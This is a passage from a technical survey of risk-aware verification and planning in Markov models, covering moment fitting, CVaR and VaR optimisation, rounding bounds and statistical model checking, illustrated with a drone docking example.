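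Fractional costs are easier to handle because, as *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes, multiplying all the costs and the limit by a common multiple of the denominators makes them whole numbers without changing any probability. But if an engineer records energy to the nearest thousandth, this scaling turns the drone's 20-unit battery into a budget of 20,000. Scaling doesn't work if a cost can take any value in a range, such as a docking attempt that uses anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 units.

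Totals can be continuous even when every cost is a whole number. For systems that run forever, modellers often discount later costs, so each step counts less than the one before. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and counts half as much as the previous step. The discounted total is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and no single value has positive probability. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test for whether any single total has positive probability in a finite chain with whole-number costs. Some total does exactly when the chain can reach a state from which every continuation has the same discounted total.

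### Fitting a curve to the moments

Ji and colleagues compute the first K moments of the total cost instead of listing the totals. The k-th moment is the mean of the total's k-th power. They then look for a curve with the same moments.

The moments come from linear equations like those for the mean. If a step costs r and the remaining cost after it is X′, the square of the total is

(r + X′)² = r² + 2r·X′ + X′².

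Taking means on both sides expresses the second moment in the current state in terms of the mean of X′, which we already know, and the unknown second moment in the next state. This again gives a linear system with one equation per state. We find the third moment from the first two in the same way, so computing K moments means solving K such systems. The costs can be any non-negative real numbers.

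For docking, each attempt costs 2 units and fails with probability 0.2, and the mean energy is 2.5. The second moment y satisfies

y = 4 + 2·2·(0.2 × 2.5) + 0.2y = 6 + 0.2y,

so y = 7.5. Subtracting 2.5² gives the variance of 1.25 that we used earlier. The third moment is 28.75. (The general formula in the paper contains a slip. Its sum runs over the next state's moments from 0 to k − 1, but it should run from 1 to k.)

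Before fitting a curve, Ji and colleagues check whether the moments already prove the requirement, using a version of Cantelli's inequality that also works with higher moments. If the inequality confirms the requirement, the algorithm can stop. This is a proof because the inequality holds for every distribution with those moments. However, the inequality can't show that a requirement fails.

Route B's Cantelli bound of 0.022 is low enough to prove a requirement at 0.95 but not at 0.99. Wang and colleagues also derive bounds from the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. For route B, this bound is 0.0060, which is low enough for 0.99. Route B also meets a requirement at 0.998, but the bound is three times too high to prove it.

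If the inequality doesn't settle the matter, the algorithm fits a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the sum of a independent exponential waiting times with the same rate λ. Its mean is a/λ and its standard deviation is √a/λ, so a larger shape parameter a makes the peak narrower relative to the mean. The probability of a value of at most x is

F(x) = 1 − Σ (λx)^j · e^(−λx) / j!, summed over j from 0 to a − 1.

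A mixture combines several such distributions with weights that add up to 1, so its curve can have several peaks. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any positive distribution.

Many different mixtures can have nearly the same first K moments. Ji and colleagues prefer the one with the highest entropy, −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx, where f is the density of the mixture. Entropy is higher when a curve is more spread out, so this choice adds as little structure as possible beyond the moments. The optimiser minimises a single loss:

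L = Σ (μ_k − μ̂_k)² − γH.

Here μ_k and μ̂_k are the k-th moments of the true distribution and the mixture, H is the entropy, and γ, which is 1 in the experiments, sets the balance between matching the moments and raising the entropy. The best fit may therefore have slightly wrong moments if that raises the entropy enough.

To make the search faster, Ji and colleagues fix the shape parameters at powers of 3, so a mixture of three components has shapes 3, 9 and 27. The optimiser adjusts only the weights and the common rate λ. To check a chance constraint, we evaluate F at the limit for each component, take the weighted sum of the results, and compare it with the required probability.

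### How close the fitted curves come

Ji and colleagues tested the method on seven models, using three moments and three components. For the MDPs, they fixed the policy first. They simulated each model a million times and measured the largest vertical gap between the fitted and simulated distribution functions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues use in statistical model checking, a curve from a million runs is within about 0.0016 of the true one with 99% confidence, which is accurate enough for this comparison.

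For the five models with whole-number costs, they also measured the gap for a histogram method from Elsayed-Aly and colleagues.

| Model | States | Largest gap, histogram | Largest gap, Erlang mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid robot | 396 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Betting game | 891 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 1,756 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Herman's protocol | 2,048 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Leader election | 1,050 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
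| Drone flight in five phases | 13 | – | 0.05 |
| Future Investor | 2,899 | – | 0.17 |

The worst result was for Future Investor, a financial-market model whose distribution has several overlapping peaks. With four moments and six components, the gap fell to 0.07. Every combination tried on this model took less than five seconds on a laptop, including the time to compute the moments.

However, adding components or moments did not always reduce the gap. With three moments, a fifth component raised it from 0.17 to 0.26, and with three components, a fifth moment raised it from 0.12 to 0.17. Ji and colleagues attribute these increases to numerical errors and to an optimiser that can miss the best fit. Even a perfect optimiser might not prevent them, because it minimises the loss rather than the gap. Ji and colleagues could identify the good settings because they had a million simulated runs to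 compare with. An engineer with a new system would need a similar simulation, which would already give a good estimate of the exceedance probability.

Two features of the method make some gaps unavoidable. First, a mixture of Erlang distributions has a smooth distribution function, while the true one may jump. On route B, 80% of runs use exactly 14 units, so the true function jumps from 0 to 0.8 there. A smooth curve has almost the same value just below 14 as at 14, so it must be wrong by at least 0.4 on one side. Ji and colleagues limit their claim about discrete costs to those with "very fine granularity", and the drone's costs are far too coarse to qualify.

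The other is specific to the experiments, where every fitted curve starts one standard deviation below the mean and so gives zero probability to lower costs. About 16% of a bell-shaped distribution lies below that point, so the gap for such a distribution is at least about 0.16.

### Which histogram was it?

The histogram results in the table are surprisingly poor. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' method for Markov chains is exact up to a chosen ε, so with ε = 0.001 its curve could not be 0.42 away from the truth. They also describe approximate histograms with a fixed number of bars, either evenly spaced or equally probable, but use them only to search for policies in MDPs.

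Ji and colleagues do not say which version they used, but gaps this large almost certainly come from a histogram with too few bars. The small gap for leader election fits this explanation, because the cost there takes at most ten values, and even a small histogram can represent them all. Herman's protocol is the clearest sign that the comparison did not use the exact method, because it is one of the PRISM benchmark chains in Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' collection and so needed no policy search.

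The results are therefore evidence that Erlang mixtures can be better than coarse histograms, but not that they are better than the exact method, which applies to all five models with whole-number costs. The mixtures are more useful for the other two models, where costs are real numbers.

### Is the error bounded?

Ji and colleagues say in their abstract that the approximation has "theoretically bounded error", and they support this with three theorems. The first rounds every cost up to a multiple of a small unit δ. The second replaces each unit of cost with a random amount that has the same mean and a small variance. The third approximates the result with a mixture of infinitely many Erlang distributions. All three concern the limit as the unit or the variance shrinks towards zero. None of them bounds the error of a mixture of three components fitted to three moments. The third theorem also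 takes its weights from the true distribution function, which the engineer doesn't know.

The first theorem is also stronger than its proof. According to the theorem, the largest gap can be made as small as desired, but the proof covers only costs at which the true function doesn't jump. Suppose a run costs 1 or √2 with equal probability. No unit divides both numbers, so rounding up always increases at least one of them. At that number, the true function has already jumped by 0.5 and the rounded one hasn't, so the largest gap is at least 0.5 however small the unit is.

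The "error bound" ε that the algorithm takes as an input doesn't limit the error of the curve. The search stops when the loss changes by less than ε from one round to the next, which can happen far from the best fit. The problem is non-convex, so it can have several local minima, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser may not find the global one. Even a perfect match of the moments would not guarantee the right curve, because different distributions can have the same first K moments.

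This matters most for strict requirements. Suppose the fitted curve gives a probability of 0.998 that a flight stays within its limit, and we somehow know that the curve is nowhere wrong by more than 0.05. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.948 to 1, so up to 52 of every 1,000 flights could exceed the limit on average, while a requirement of 0.998 allows only 2. To prove that requirement, the fitted probability would have to be at least 1.048, which is impossible. With a gap of 0.05, the strictest requirement we can prove from the curve is 0.95, and with a gap of 0.17 it is 0.83.

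The error in the upper tail may be much smaller than the largest gap, since both curves approach 1 there, but the evaluation doesn't measure the tail separately. Until someone measures it, the fitted curve is reasonable for seeing a distribution's general shape or comparing designs that differ by tens of percentage points. It can't distinguish the drone's two routes, whose probabilities of staying within 20 units differ by 0.0027.

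### Rounding up and rounding down

A simpler way to handle real-valued costs is to round them to a grid and use the exact method. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) rounds rewards down to multiples of a small unit, and *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) rounds them up. Running the method once with costs rounded down and once with costs rounded up gives a lower and an upper bound on the exceedance probability.

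As we saw earlier, rounding every cost up gives an upper bound on this probability. Rounding every cost down gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between the two results, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Suppose the flight on route B still uses 12 units, but each docking attempt uses a random amount of energy, equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 units. The battery then has 8 units left for docking. Three attempts always fit into that, four fit half the time, and five almost never do. The true exceedance probability is 0.0048. Rounding gives the following bounds:

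| Grid | Costs rounded down | Costs rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 0.0014 | 0.0076 |
| 0.1 units | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |

The coarse grid is enough to prove that the drone stays within 20 units with probability at least 0.99. It doesn't show whether the drone meets a requirement of 0.998, because the permitted exceedance probability of 0.002 lies between the two bounds. With the finer grid, even the lower bound is above 0.002, so the drone fails the requirement. An engineer can therefore start with a coarse grid and refine it only if the bounds are inconclusive.

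Finer grids take more work, since a unit of 0.1 turns a budget of 20 into 200 units. Long runs need especially fine grids because each step adds a rounding error of up to δ. In the proof of their first theorem, Ji and colleagues show that the probability of the total error reaching e is at most δ/e times the mean number of steps. For a mission that takes 100 steps on average, a grid of 0.0001 keeps the probability of a total error of 1 or more to at most 1%. This bound applies to the rounded chain but not to the fitted curve.

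The two bounds may also fail to meet if many runs cost exactly the limit, because rounding up can push all of them over it. Checking a slightly higher limit shows whether this is the cause. As before, the upper bound must include the probability of any unfinished runs.

CVaR needs a finer grid than an exceedance probability does. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, prove upper and lower bounds on the best CVaR that any policy can achieve with discounted costs. Discounting would take the running total off the grid even if every cost were on it, so they round the total after each step. With grid spacing Δ and discount factor d, each bound is within

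d/(1 − d) · Δ/(1 − α)

of the true value. At level 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.95, a grid of 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 1.9 units. The division by 1 − α makes the guarantee 100 times weaker at this level than for the mean. In their experiment with a robot that has to avoid craters, the two bounds moved together as the grid became finer. The formula gives no guarantee without discounting, because it grows without limit as d approaches 1.

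### Proofs about programs

Rounding still requires the computer to work through every state and cost. *Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) instead works with systems written as probabilistic programs, which are programs that can make random choices. It transforms the program so that a question about the distribution becomes a question about a mean, for which proof methods and tools already exist.

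Suppose we want the mean of f(X), where X is the total cost and f is a function that never decreases. The transformed program keeps a running total τ. Whenever the original program adds a cost a, the new one adds

f(τ + a) − f(τ)

instead, and then increases τ by a. Over a run, everything except the final value cancels out, so the new total is f(X). Choosing f(x) = x² gives the second moment. Choosing a function that is 1 from some threshold upwards and 0 below it gives the probability of reaching that threshold. For the expected excess over a budget b, we use max(x − b, 0).

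Adding the differences as the program runs gives a program that never ends its correct cost, which is infinite if f grows without limit. Counting the cost and applying f once at the end would seem simpler, but it would give such a program a cost of zero.

One of Schröer and Katoen's examples is a web server that repeats a database call until it succeeds. Each call takes one second and succeeds with probability 1/2, so the mean time is 2 seconds. A second version spends half a second setting up a cache, after which each call succeeds with probability 2/3. Its mean time is also 2 seconds, but the variance falls from 2 to 0.75.

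To prove a bound for a loop, the user proposes a formula for the mean cost still to come, called an invariant. If one more pass through the loop never makes the expected value larger than the formula, the formula is a valid upper bound. For the second moment of the first server's time, the invariant is 4τ + 6. The next call adds (τ + 1)² − τ² = 2τ + 1, and with probability 1/2 the loop continues with τ + 1:

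(2τ + 1) + ½ · (4(τ + 1) + 6) = 4τ + 6.

At the start τ is 0, so the second moment is at most 6. In this case it is exactly 6, and subtracting 2² gives the variance of 2. In general, an upper bound on the variance also requires a lower bound on the mean, because the formula subtracts the square of the mean.

The same method verifies the drone's requirement. On route B, the battery is too small if docking takes at least five attempts. Let q be the probability that an attempt fails. After n ≤ 4 failed attempts, the probability of needing a fifth is q^(4−n). This is a valid invariant because the next attempt fails with probability q, and q · q^(4−n−1) = q^(4−n). At the start, the probability is q⁴, or 0.0016 for q = 0.2. The proof works for every q, so route B meets the 0.998 requirement whenever each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.789. A numerical calculation would have to be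 repeated for each value of q.

A bound on expected excess also bounds CVaR, through the budget formula. Schröer and Katoen show that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts beyond the first N is (1 − p)^N/p. The drone's battery allows four attempts, so the expected excess is 0.2⁴/0.8 = 0.002 attempts, or 0.004 units. With a budget of 20 units, the CVaR bound is again 20.4 units.

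These proofs need no grid, because costs can be any non-negative real numbers. They also work with infinitely many states. Schröer and Katoen verify a bound of x² + 3x on the second moment for a random walk that starts at x and can move arbitrarily far before it stops. However, their language allows only discrete choices. If a docking attempt can use anything from 1.5 to 2.5 units, the simplest solution is to count every attempt as 2.5. Only three attempts are then certain to fit within the budget, and the proven upper bound on the exceedance probability is 0.008, almost twice the true value.

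The main difficulty is finding the invariant. The verifier, Caesar, checks an invariant automatically, but the user has to supply it. The earlier tool by Wang and colleagues finds bounds on moments automatically, but turning these into bounds on tail probabilities again requires loose inequalities.

The transformation also assumes that the program leaves no choices open. If a controller can choose its actions, the counter τ gives it extra information, the run's cost so far, which it may be able to use to make better choices.

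## How are decisions chosen when the tail matters?

A controller that keeps track of the energy used so far can take risks while the battery is full and play safe when it is nearly empty. Suppose the drone can also dock slowly, which takes 4 units and always succeeds. A fast attempt still takes 2 units and succeeds with probability 0.8. On route B, the drone reaches the station with 8 of its 20 units left, and it could follow any of these policies:

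| Docking policy on route B | Probability of staying within 20 units | Mean total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.9984 | 14.5 |
| Always slow | 1 | 16 |
| Fast until 4 units remain, then slow | 1 | 14.56 |

Under the third policy, the drone makes up to two fast attempts. If both fail, it has 4 units left and docks slowly. The mean energy for docking is 2 + 0.2 × (2 + 0.2 × 4) = 2.56 units. This policy is as safe as always docking slowly, and it uses only 0.06 units more on average than always docking fast.

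A policy that depends only on the drone's state can't achieve this, because the state is "at the station" before every attempt, however much energy is left. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because if the drone docks fast with any positive probability p, four fast failures in a row have probability (0.2p)⁴. Such a policy can rule out an empty battery only by always docking slowly.

The choice of route also changes if the drone keeps track of the energy it has used. On route A, it arrives with 10 units left in calm air and 4 in a headwind. If it docks fast until 4 units remain and then slowly, it never runs out, and it uses 13.26 units in total on average, less than on route B.

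A controller that minimises the mean doesn't need to track the energy already used. That energy adds the same amount to the mean of every option, so it can't change which option has the lowest mean.

### Planning with the remaining budget

The most direct method adds the remaining budget to the state. Let V(c) be the highest probability of docking with c units left, and let S(c) be 1 if c is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. For even budgets of 2 or more,

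V(c) = max( 0.8 + 0.2 · V(c − 2), S(c) ).

Starting from V(0) = 0, this gives V(2) = 0.8. With 4 units left, a fast attempt gives a probability of 0.96 and a slow one gives 1, so the drone should dock slowly. With 6 or 8 units left, both options give 1. A model checker that maximises only this probability may therefore return the policy of always docking slowly, which has a mean of 16 units. To find the policy with a mean of 14.56, it must also minimise the mean among the policies with the highest probability.

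The same calculation gives the lowest possible VaR. On route B at level 0.99, it is 16 units, 12 for the flight and 4 for docking.

Many missions have more than one limit. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* extends its commuting example to require a plan that takes at most 40 minutes with probability 80% and costs at most 10 dollars with probability 50%. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) solves such problems by expanding each state of the model to include a running total for every cost.

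The resulting model grows quickly. A limit of 20 units of energy needs 22 values, from 0 to 20 and "exceeded", and a limit of 30 minutes needs 32. Together they turn a model with 10,000 states into one with about 7 million. A third limit of 50 units brings it to 366 million.

In *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (2020), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues avoid building this model all at once. Their algorithm starts with the smallest budgets and solves one combination at a time, like Hahn and Hartmanns's algorithms for a single limit. This saves memory, but the number of combinations still grows with each additional limit.

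With several objectives, there is usually no single best policy, so the algorithm looks for the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. It assigns a weight to each objective, finds the best policy for the weighted sum, and repeats this with other weights. For route B, the front includes a policy that always docks fast and one that docks fast only until 4 units remain. Moving from the first to the second takes an extra 0.06 units per flight and prevents 16 empty batteries in 10,000 flights, or 37.5 units for each one prevented. With fast docking only, switching from route A to route B took about 520 extra units for each empty battery prevented.

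### Minimising CVaR

The formula for CVaR as a minimum over a budget b makes it possible to minimise CVaR in much the same way. For every b, the planner finds the policy with the smallest expected excess, and it then picks the b that gives the lowest CVaR. The remaining budget again becomes part of the state. For docking, the results are:

| Budget left at the station | Smallest expected excess | Best next attempt |
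|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.5 | Fast |
| 4 | 0 | Slow |
| 6 or more | 0 | Either |

The drone's best choice changes twice as the remaining budget shrinks. With plenty left, either fast or slow docking keeps the run within budget. With 4 units left, only slow docking is certain to. Once the budget is gone, every further unit counts in full, so the drone should go back to docking fast, which minimises the mean cost.

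On route B at level 0.99, a total budget of 16 leaves 4 units for docking and gives a CVaR of 16. A budget of 14 leaves only 2 and gives 14 + 100 × 0.5 = 64. The best budget is therefore 16, and the drone always docks slowly. The CVaR query now returns 16, down from 20 when the drone could only dock fast.

However, when a specification only limits CVaR, the engineer should usually minimise the mean among the policies that meet the limit, rather than minimise CVaR itself. If the limit is 20, for example, the drone can take route A and dock fast until 4 units remain, with a mean of 13.26 units instead of 16.

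Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, gives two exact algorithms for whole-number costs. The first guesses the VaR of the best policy, solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) over all policies with that VaR, and then tries the next value. The VaR of the best policy can't exceed the CVaR of any policy found so far, so the algorithm can stop once its guess exceeds the lowest CVaR found. With a small change, it can also find the policy with the lowest mean cost under a CVaR limit.

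For each state and budget, the second algorithm stores the trade-off between the probability of finishing within the budget and the expected cost that remains afterwards. The achievable combinations form a polygon, which the algorithm computes from the polygons for smaller budgets. On a grid with 12,796 states, where a robot must get past a wandering janitor, the algorithm took 221 seconds. Finding the lowest mean took 15 seconds, and the linear programs took over an hour. On a model of a wireless network protocol with 87,345 states, the algorithm took about a second, as did finding the lowest mean. The costs in these models are small (the highest CVaR is 167), so there are few budgets to consider.

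Another method tracks the risk level instead of the budget. It divides the worst 1% of runs among the possible next states and evaluates each state at its own risk level. For a fixed policy, the highest result over all such divisions is the correct CVaR. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this popular approach can fail to find the best policy, contrary to earlier claims.

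A small example shows why. A fair coin decides which of two states a robot enters. In one, the rest of the task costs 5. In the other, the robot chooses between a fixed cost of 10 and a gamble that costs 0 or 16 with equal probability. At level 0.5, the CVaR is 10 with the fixed cost and 10.5 with the gamble, but the method returns 9, which no policy achieves. The method lets the robot choose a different action for each way of dividing the worst half of runs between the two states, although a real robot has to choose one action, and that action determines which runs are the worst. At the division that gives 9, the two actions tie, so the method might choose the gamble, even though its CVaR is higher.

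A similar method does find the best policy for VaR. The goal is the same from every next state, to keep as many runs as possible within one limit, so the conflict doesn't arise.

### A histogram for every state

Distributional value iteration stores a histogram of the remaining cost for each state, while ordinary value iteration stores only the mean. In the version that Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use, every histogram starts with all its probability at a cost of 0. In each round, for every action in every state, the algorithm combines the histograms of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the step. It then keeps the histogram of the best action in each state.

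The bars usually have fixed positions, so when a shifted bar falls between two of them, the algorithm splits its probability between them. With bars 2.5 units apart, for example, a cost of 1 becomes 0 with probability 0.6 and 2.5 with probability 0.4. This keeps the mean the same but widens the distribution. Using more bars reduces this error but takes longer to compute.

If the best action is the one with the lowest mean, the algorithm finds the same policies as ordinary value iteration, although it may fail to settle when two policies have the same mean but different distributions. To minimise CVaR, Elsayed-Aly and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and choose the action with the smallest expected excess. They compared the two versions on five models:

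| Model | Mean cost when minimising the mean / CVaR | CVaR when minimising the mean / CVaR | Run time in seconds when minimising the mean / CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 61.9 / 85.3 | 98.0 / 92.2 | under 1 / 36 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 359.3 / 370.1 | 474.6 / 458.6 | under 1 / 72 |
| Grid robot | 402.7 / 402.9 | 479.2 / 478.4 | 97 / 15,051 |
| Unmanned aircraft | 123.8 / 134.9 | 168.8 / 169.1 | 4 / 2,366 |
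| Robot with a battery | 184.0 / 184.6 | 382.0 / 380.9 | 108 / 9,384 |

In the betting game, a player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. The cost is 100 minus the final amount. The policy with the lowest mean cost ends with 38.1 units on average, but only 2.0 in its worst share of games. The policy with the lowest CVaR ends with 7.8 units in its worst share of games, more than the player started with, but only 14.7 on average. Someone who plays once and can't afford to lose might accept the lower average, but someone who plays every day would not.

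The trade-off is better in the deep-sea search, where CVaR falls by 3.4% and mean cost rises by 3.0%. On the other three models, the computed CVaR changes by less than 0.3%, although the run time is 87 to 592 times as long.

The spacing of the budgets may explain some of these small gains. For the grid robot, Elsayed-Aly and colleagues use 101 budgets from 0 to 600, spaced 6 units apart, and after each step the algorithm rounds the remaining budget down to one of these values. If a step costs 1 unit, a budget of 600 becomes 594 instead of 599. After at most 100 such steps, the recorded budget is 0, and from then on the policy minimises only the mean. The betting game, which shows the largest gain, also has 101 budgets, but they run from 0 to 100, so whole-number costs need no rounding.

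A spacing of 1 would remove this error for the grid robot, but it would require 601 budgets. Run time grows roughly in proportion to the number of budgets, so the calculation would take about 25 hours instead of four.

### What rechecking a policy proves

Once the algorithm has chosen a policy, its approximate histograms are no longer needed. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues rechecked every policy they found by running the forward algorithm on the chain it induces.

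For the unmanned aircraft, the recheck reversed the result. The computed CVaR was 168.8 for the policy with the lowest mean and 169.1 for the policy meant to reduce CVaR, so the second policy looked worse. The recheck gave 169.6 for the first and still about 169.1 for the second. The second policy is therefore better, but only by 0.5 units (0.3%), and it raises the mean mission time by almost 11 units, so few operators would choose it.

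For the grid robot, the recheck found errors of 1.95% and 2.00% in the two CVaRs, but the computed values differ by only 0.17%. The published results don't give the direction of the errors. If both values are too high or both are too low, the policy for low CVaR is better by at most about 1 unit. If one is too high and the other too low, either policy could be better by up to 20 units.

Rechecking gives the true mean, VaR and CVaR of one policy, up to the chosen accuracy. If the specification requires a CVaR of at most 20 and the recheck gives 19, the policy satisfies it, whether or not a better one exists. But if the recheck gives 21, another policy might still meet the limit. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on the CVaR of every policy. Meggendorfer's exact algorithms provide one for whole-number costs, and the bounds by Muni and colleagues provide one for discounted costs.

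### Why entropic risk is easier

A controller can minimise entropic risk without remembering the cost so far because the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(γ · (cost so far + remaining cost)) = exp(γ · cost so far) × exp(γ · remaining cost).

The first factor is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. One number per state is enough, as it is for the mean.

For the drone, let w be the mean of exp(γ · docking energy) when it always docks fast. Then

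w = e^(2γ) · (0.8 + 0.2w),

while slow docking gives e^(4γ). Comparing the two shows that fast docking is better when γ is below about 0.69, and slow docking is better above that. Apart from a tie at that exact value, no γ favours two fast attempts followed by a slow one. Entropic risk is easy to minimise because it ignores the energy already used, which also means that it can't find the policy that suits the battery best.

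It still bounds the exceedance probability, because Markov's inequality also applies to exp(γX). If the drone always docks fast on route B, the best such bound on the probability of needing 22 units or more is 0.016. This is tighter than Cantelli's bound of 0.022 but ten times the true value of 0.0016.

With discounting, later costs count for less, so the best action can also depend on the time. According to *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026), the policy still needs nothing beyond the state and the time, but only if the objective is a sum of costs. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should divide its time as evenly as possible among three rooms. In tasks of this kind, the best policy generally depends on where the robot has already been, even with entropic risk.

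### How hard these problems are

Finding the policy with the lowest mean takes polynomial time, but both of Meggendorfer's algorithms for optimising the tail take exponential time in the worst case, because the VaR can be exponentially large. The policy that optimises the tail can also need an exponential amount of memory. In one constructed example, small groups of runs reach a decision point one after another. The choice doesn't matter for early groups, and late groups should minimise the mean, but the group at the boundary of the worst share needs the safe action. The policy has to count an exponential number of steps to identify that group.

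Meggendorfer conjectures that minimising CVaR is EXPTIME-complete, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. In 2019, researchers proved that a simpler problem is EXPTIME-complete, answering a question first asked in 1987. That problem is to decide whether a policy can reach a goal within a given number of steps with at least a given probability.

Some other objectives are easier. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) finds that adding a CVaR requirement to a single long-run average cost per step doesn't increase the computational complexity, but the problem becomes NP-hard with several such costs.

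Total cost is still hard to optimise when we count only the runs that reach the goal. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) cites an exponential-time algorithm for optimising the mean cost of those runs when costs are non-negative. It also cites a proof that comparing the best mean with a threshold is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

Negative costs are a much more serious problem. They occur, for example, if the drone can recharge on the way and the model subtracts the new energy from the total. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) proves that an algorithm for comparing the best CVaR with a threshold would also solve the Positivity problem. That problem is to decide whether every number in a sequence is non-negative, where each number is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few. Nobody knows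 an algorithm that solves it in every case. The modeller can avoid the difficulty by treating the battery's charge as part of the state and measuring a different cost, such as time.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

A policy that minimises CVaR at take-off can seem unreasonable later in the flight. Suppose route B is closed and the drone must minimise its CVaR at level 0.9 on route A. Headwind flights are exactly a tenth of all flights. If the calm flights use at most 18 units, the headwind flights are the worst tenth, so the CVaR is their mean. Fast docking minimises this mean, at 16 + 2.5 = 18.5 units.

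Under the best plan, therefore, a drone in a headwind docks fast, even though it has only 4 units left and slow docking would certainly succeed. With fast docking, there is a 0.04 probability that two attempts both fail and leave the drone without power. An operator who recalculated the CVaR at the station, still at level 0.9, would get 5 units for fast docking and 4 for slow docking, and would change the plan.

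One reply is that the operator at the station is minimising the wrong quantity. All headwind flights belong to the worst tenth of flights, so the CVaR at take-off depends on their mean, not on the worst tenth among them. If every operator switched to slow docking in a headwind, the CVaR at take-off would rise from 18.5 to 20. A controller that keeps the budget it chose at take-off and minimises the expected excess over it never has a reason to change its plan.

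This reply is correct about CVaR, but it doesn't make fast docking sensible for this drone, because CVaR doesn't include the battery's limit. If running out of energy is the harm, the controller should maximise the probability of using no more than 20 units. That probability is itself a mean, so the best plan at take-off remains the best throughout the flight. In a headwind, that plan is to dock slowly.

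Another reply is to use a time-consistent measure, such as a one-step CVaR applied repeatedly, but this can be extremely cautious. At level 0.9, the worst tenth of outcomes of a fast attempt are all failures. The risk v of always docking fast must then satisfy v = 2 + v, so it is infinite, as it would be if every attempt failed. The true mean is 2.5 units.

Keeping to the original CVaR plan is reasonable if the operator cares about the distribution over all flights and the costs are money or time, but harder to defend if particular people bear the risk. On a windy day, someone who lives under the route gains nothing from a low CVaR at take-off.

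### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

All these methods require a model with known probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a controller instead improves its policy through repeated attempts. Recent work on VaR measures regret, the gap between the VaR of the best policy and that of the policy in use, summed over all attempts. If regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, the average gap shrinks towards zero.

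Because VaR can jump, a small estimation error can make a bad policy look good. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of attempts but contains the factor (2/κ)^H. H is the number of steps in an attempt, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the VaR is more sensitive. With H = 10 and κ = 0.1, this factor is about 10¹³. The regret per attempt can't exceed 10, so the bound is useless until the controller has made more than 10²⁶ attempts.

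*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) removes the exponential dependence on H. Its algorithm smooths out the jumps by averaging the VaR over a narrow range of levels next to the target, and it narrows that range as it collects data. The part of the bound that grows with √T is now only quadratic in H. But the bound also has a fixed term proportional to e^(τ/ρ), where τ is the target share of worst outcomes and ρ is the distance from that share to the nearest jump on one side.

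In the drone example, this term is very sensitive to the level. If the drone always docks fast on route B, 0.8% of runs use more than 18 units. At level 0.99, τ is 0.01 and ρ is at most 0.002, so e^(τ/ρ) is at least e⁵, or about 150. At level 0.9919, ρ is at most 0.0001, and the same term is at least e⁸¹, or about 10³⁵. An engineer could avoid this by choosing a slightly different level, but finding a good one requires knowing the distribution.

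The 2026 paper proves that some dependence on ρ is unavoidable, because any learning algorithm has regret at least proportional to √T/ρ on some systems with only two states. It also proves that calculating the VaR exactly is PP-hard, even for a fixed policy in a two-state model. The upper bound on regret assumes an exact planner, which can be too slow to run, so the experiments use an approximate planner that the bound doesn't cover.

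Both algorithms are also optimistic, meaning that they assume the most favourable probabilities that fit the data so far and try the policy that would then be best. This explores efficiently, but a drone that learned to dock this way would use risky policies until enough flights had gone badly.

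## What can simulation establish?

Reinforcement learning often produces a policy represented by a neural network. To check such a policy exactly, a model checker would have to list every state the system can reach under it, which is often impossible. Statistical model checking only requires running the policy. A program simulates k independent runs, records the cost of each, and estimates a property of the cost distribution, along with a confidence interval. At a 95% confidence level, at most 5% of the intervals the method produces miss the true value.

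A simulator stores only the current state, so its workload depends on the number and length of the runs, not on the number of states. One benchmark below has 17 billion states. Computing just its mean with the usual equations would require storing one number per state, or 136 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) use simulation to check robots built with the ROS 2 software framework, because exhaustive model checking can't handle the robots' state spaces. Their tool translates a robot's complete control system into a formal model. In a case study on handling objects, it found design problems, and each check took less than a second. They acknowledge that simulation can miss rare cases.

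For learned controllers, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, in which the simulator runs the network to get the next action whenever the simulated model reaches a choice. The engineer needs an executable model of everything around the network, but doesn't need to understand the network itself. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar approach to a small racing car and an underwater vehicle.

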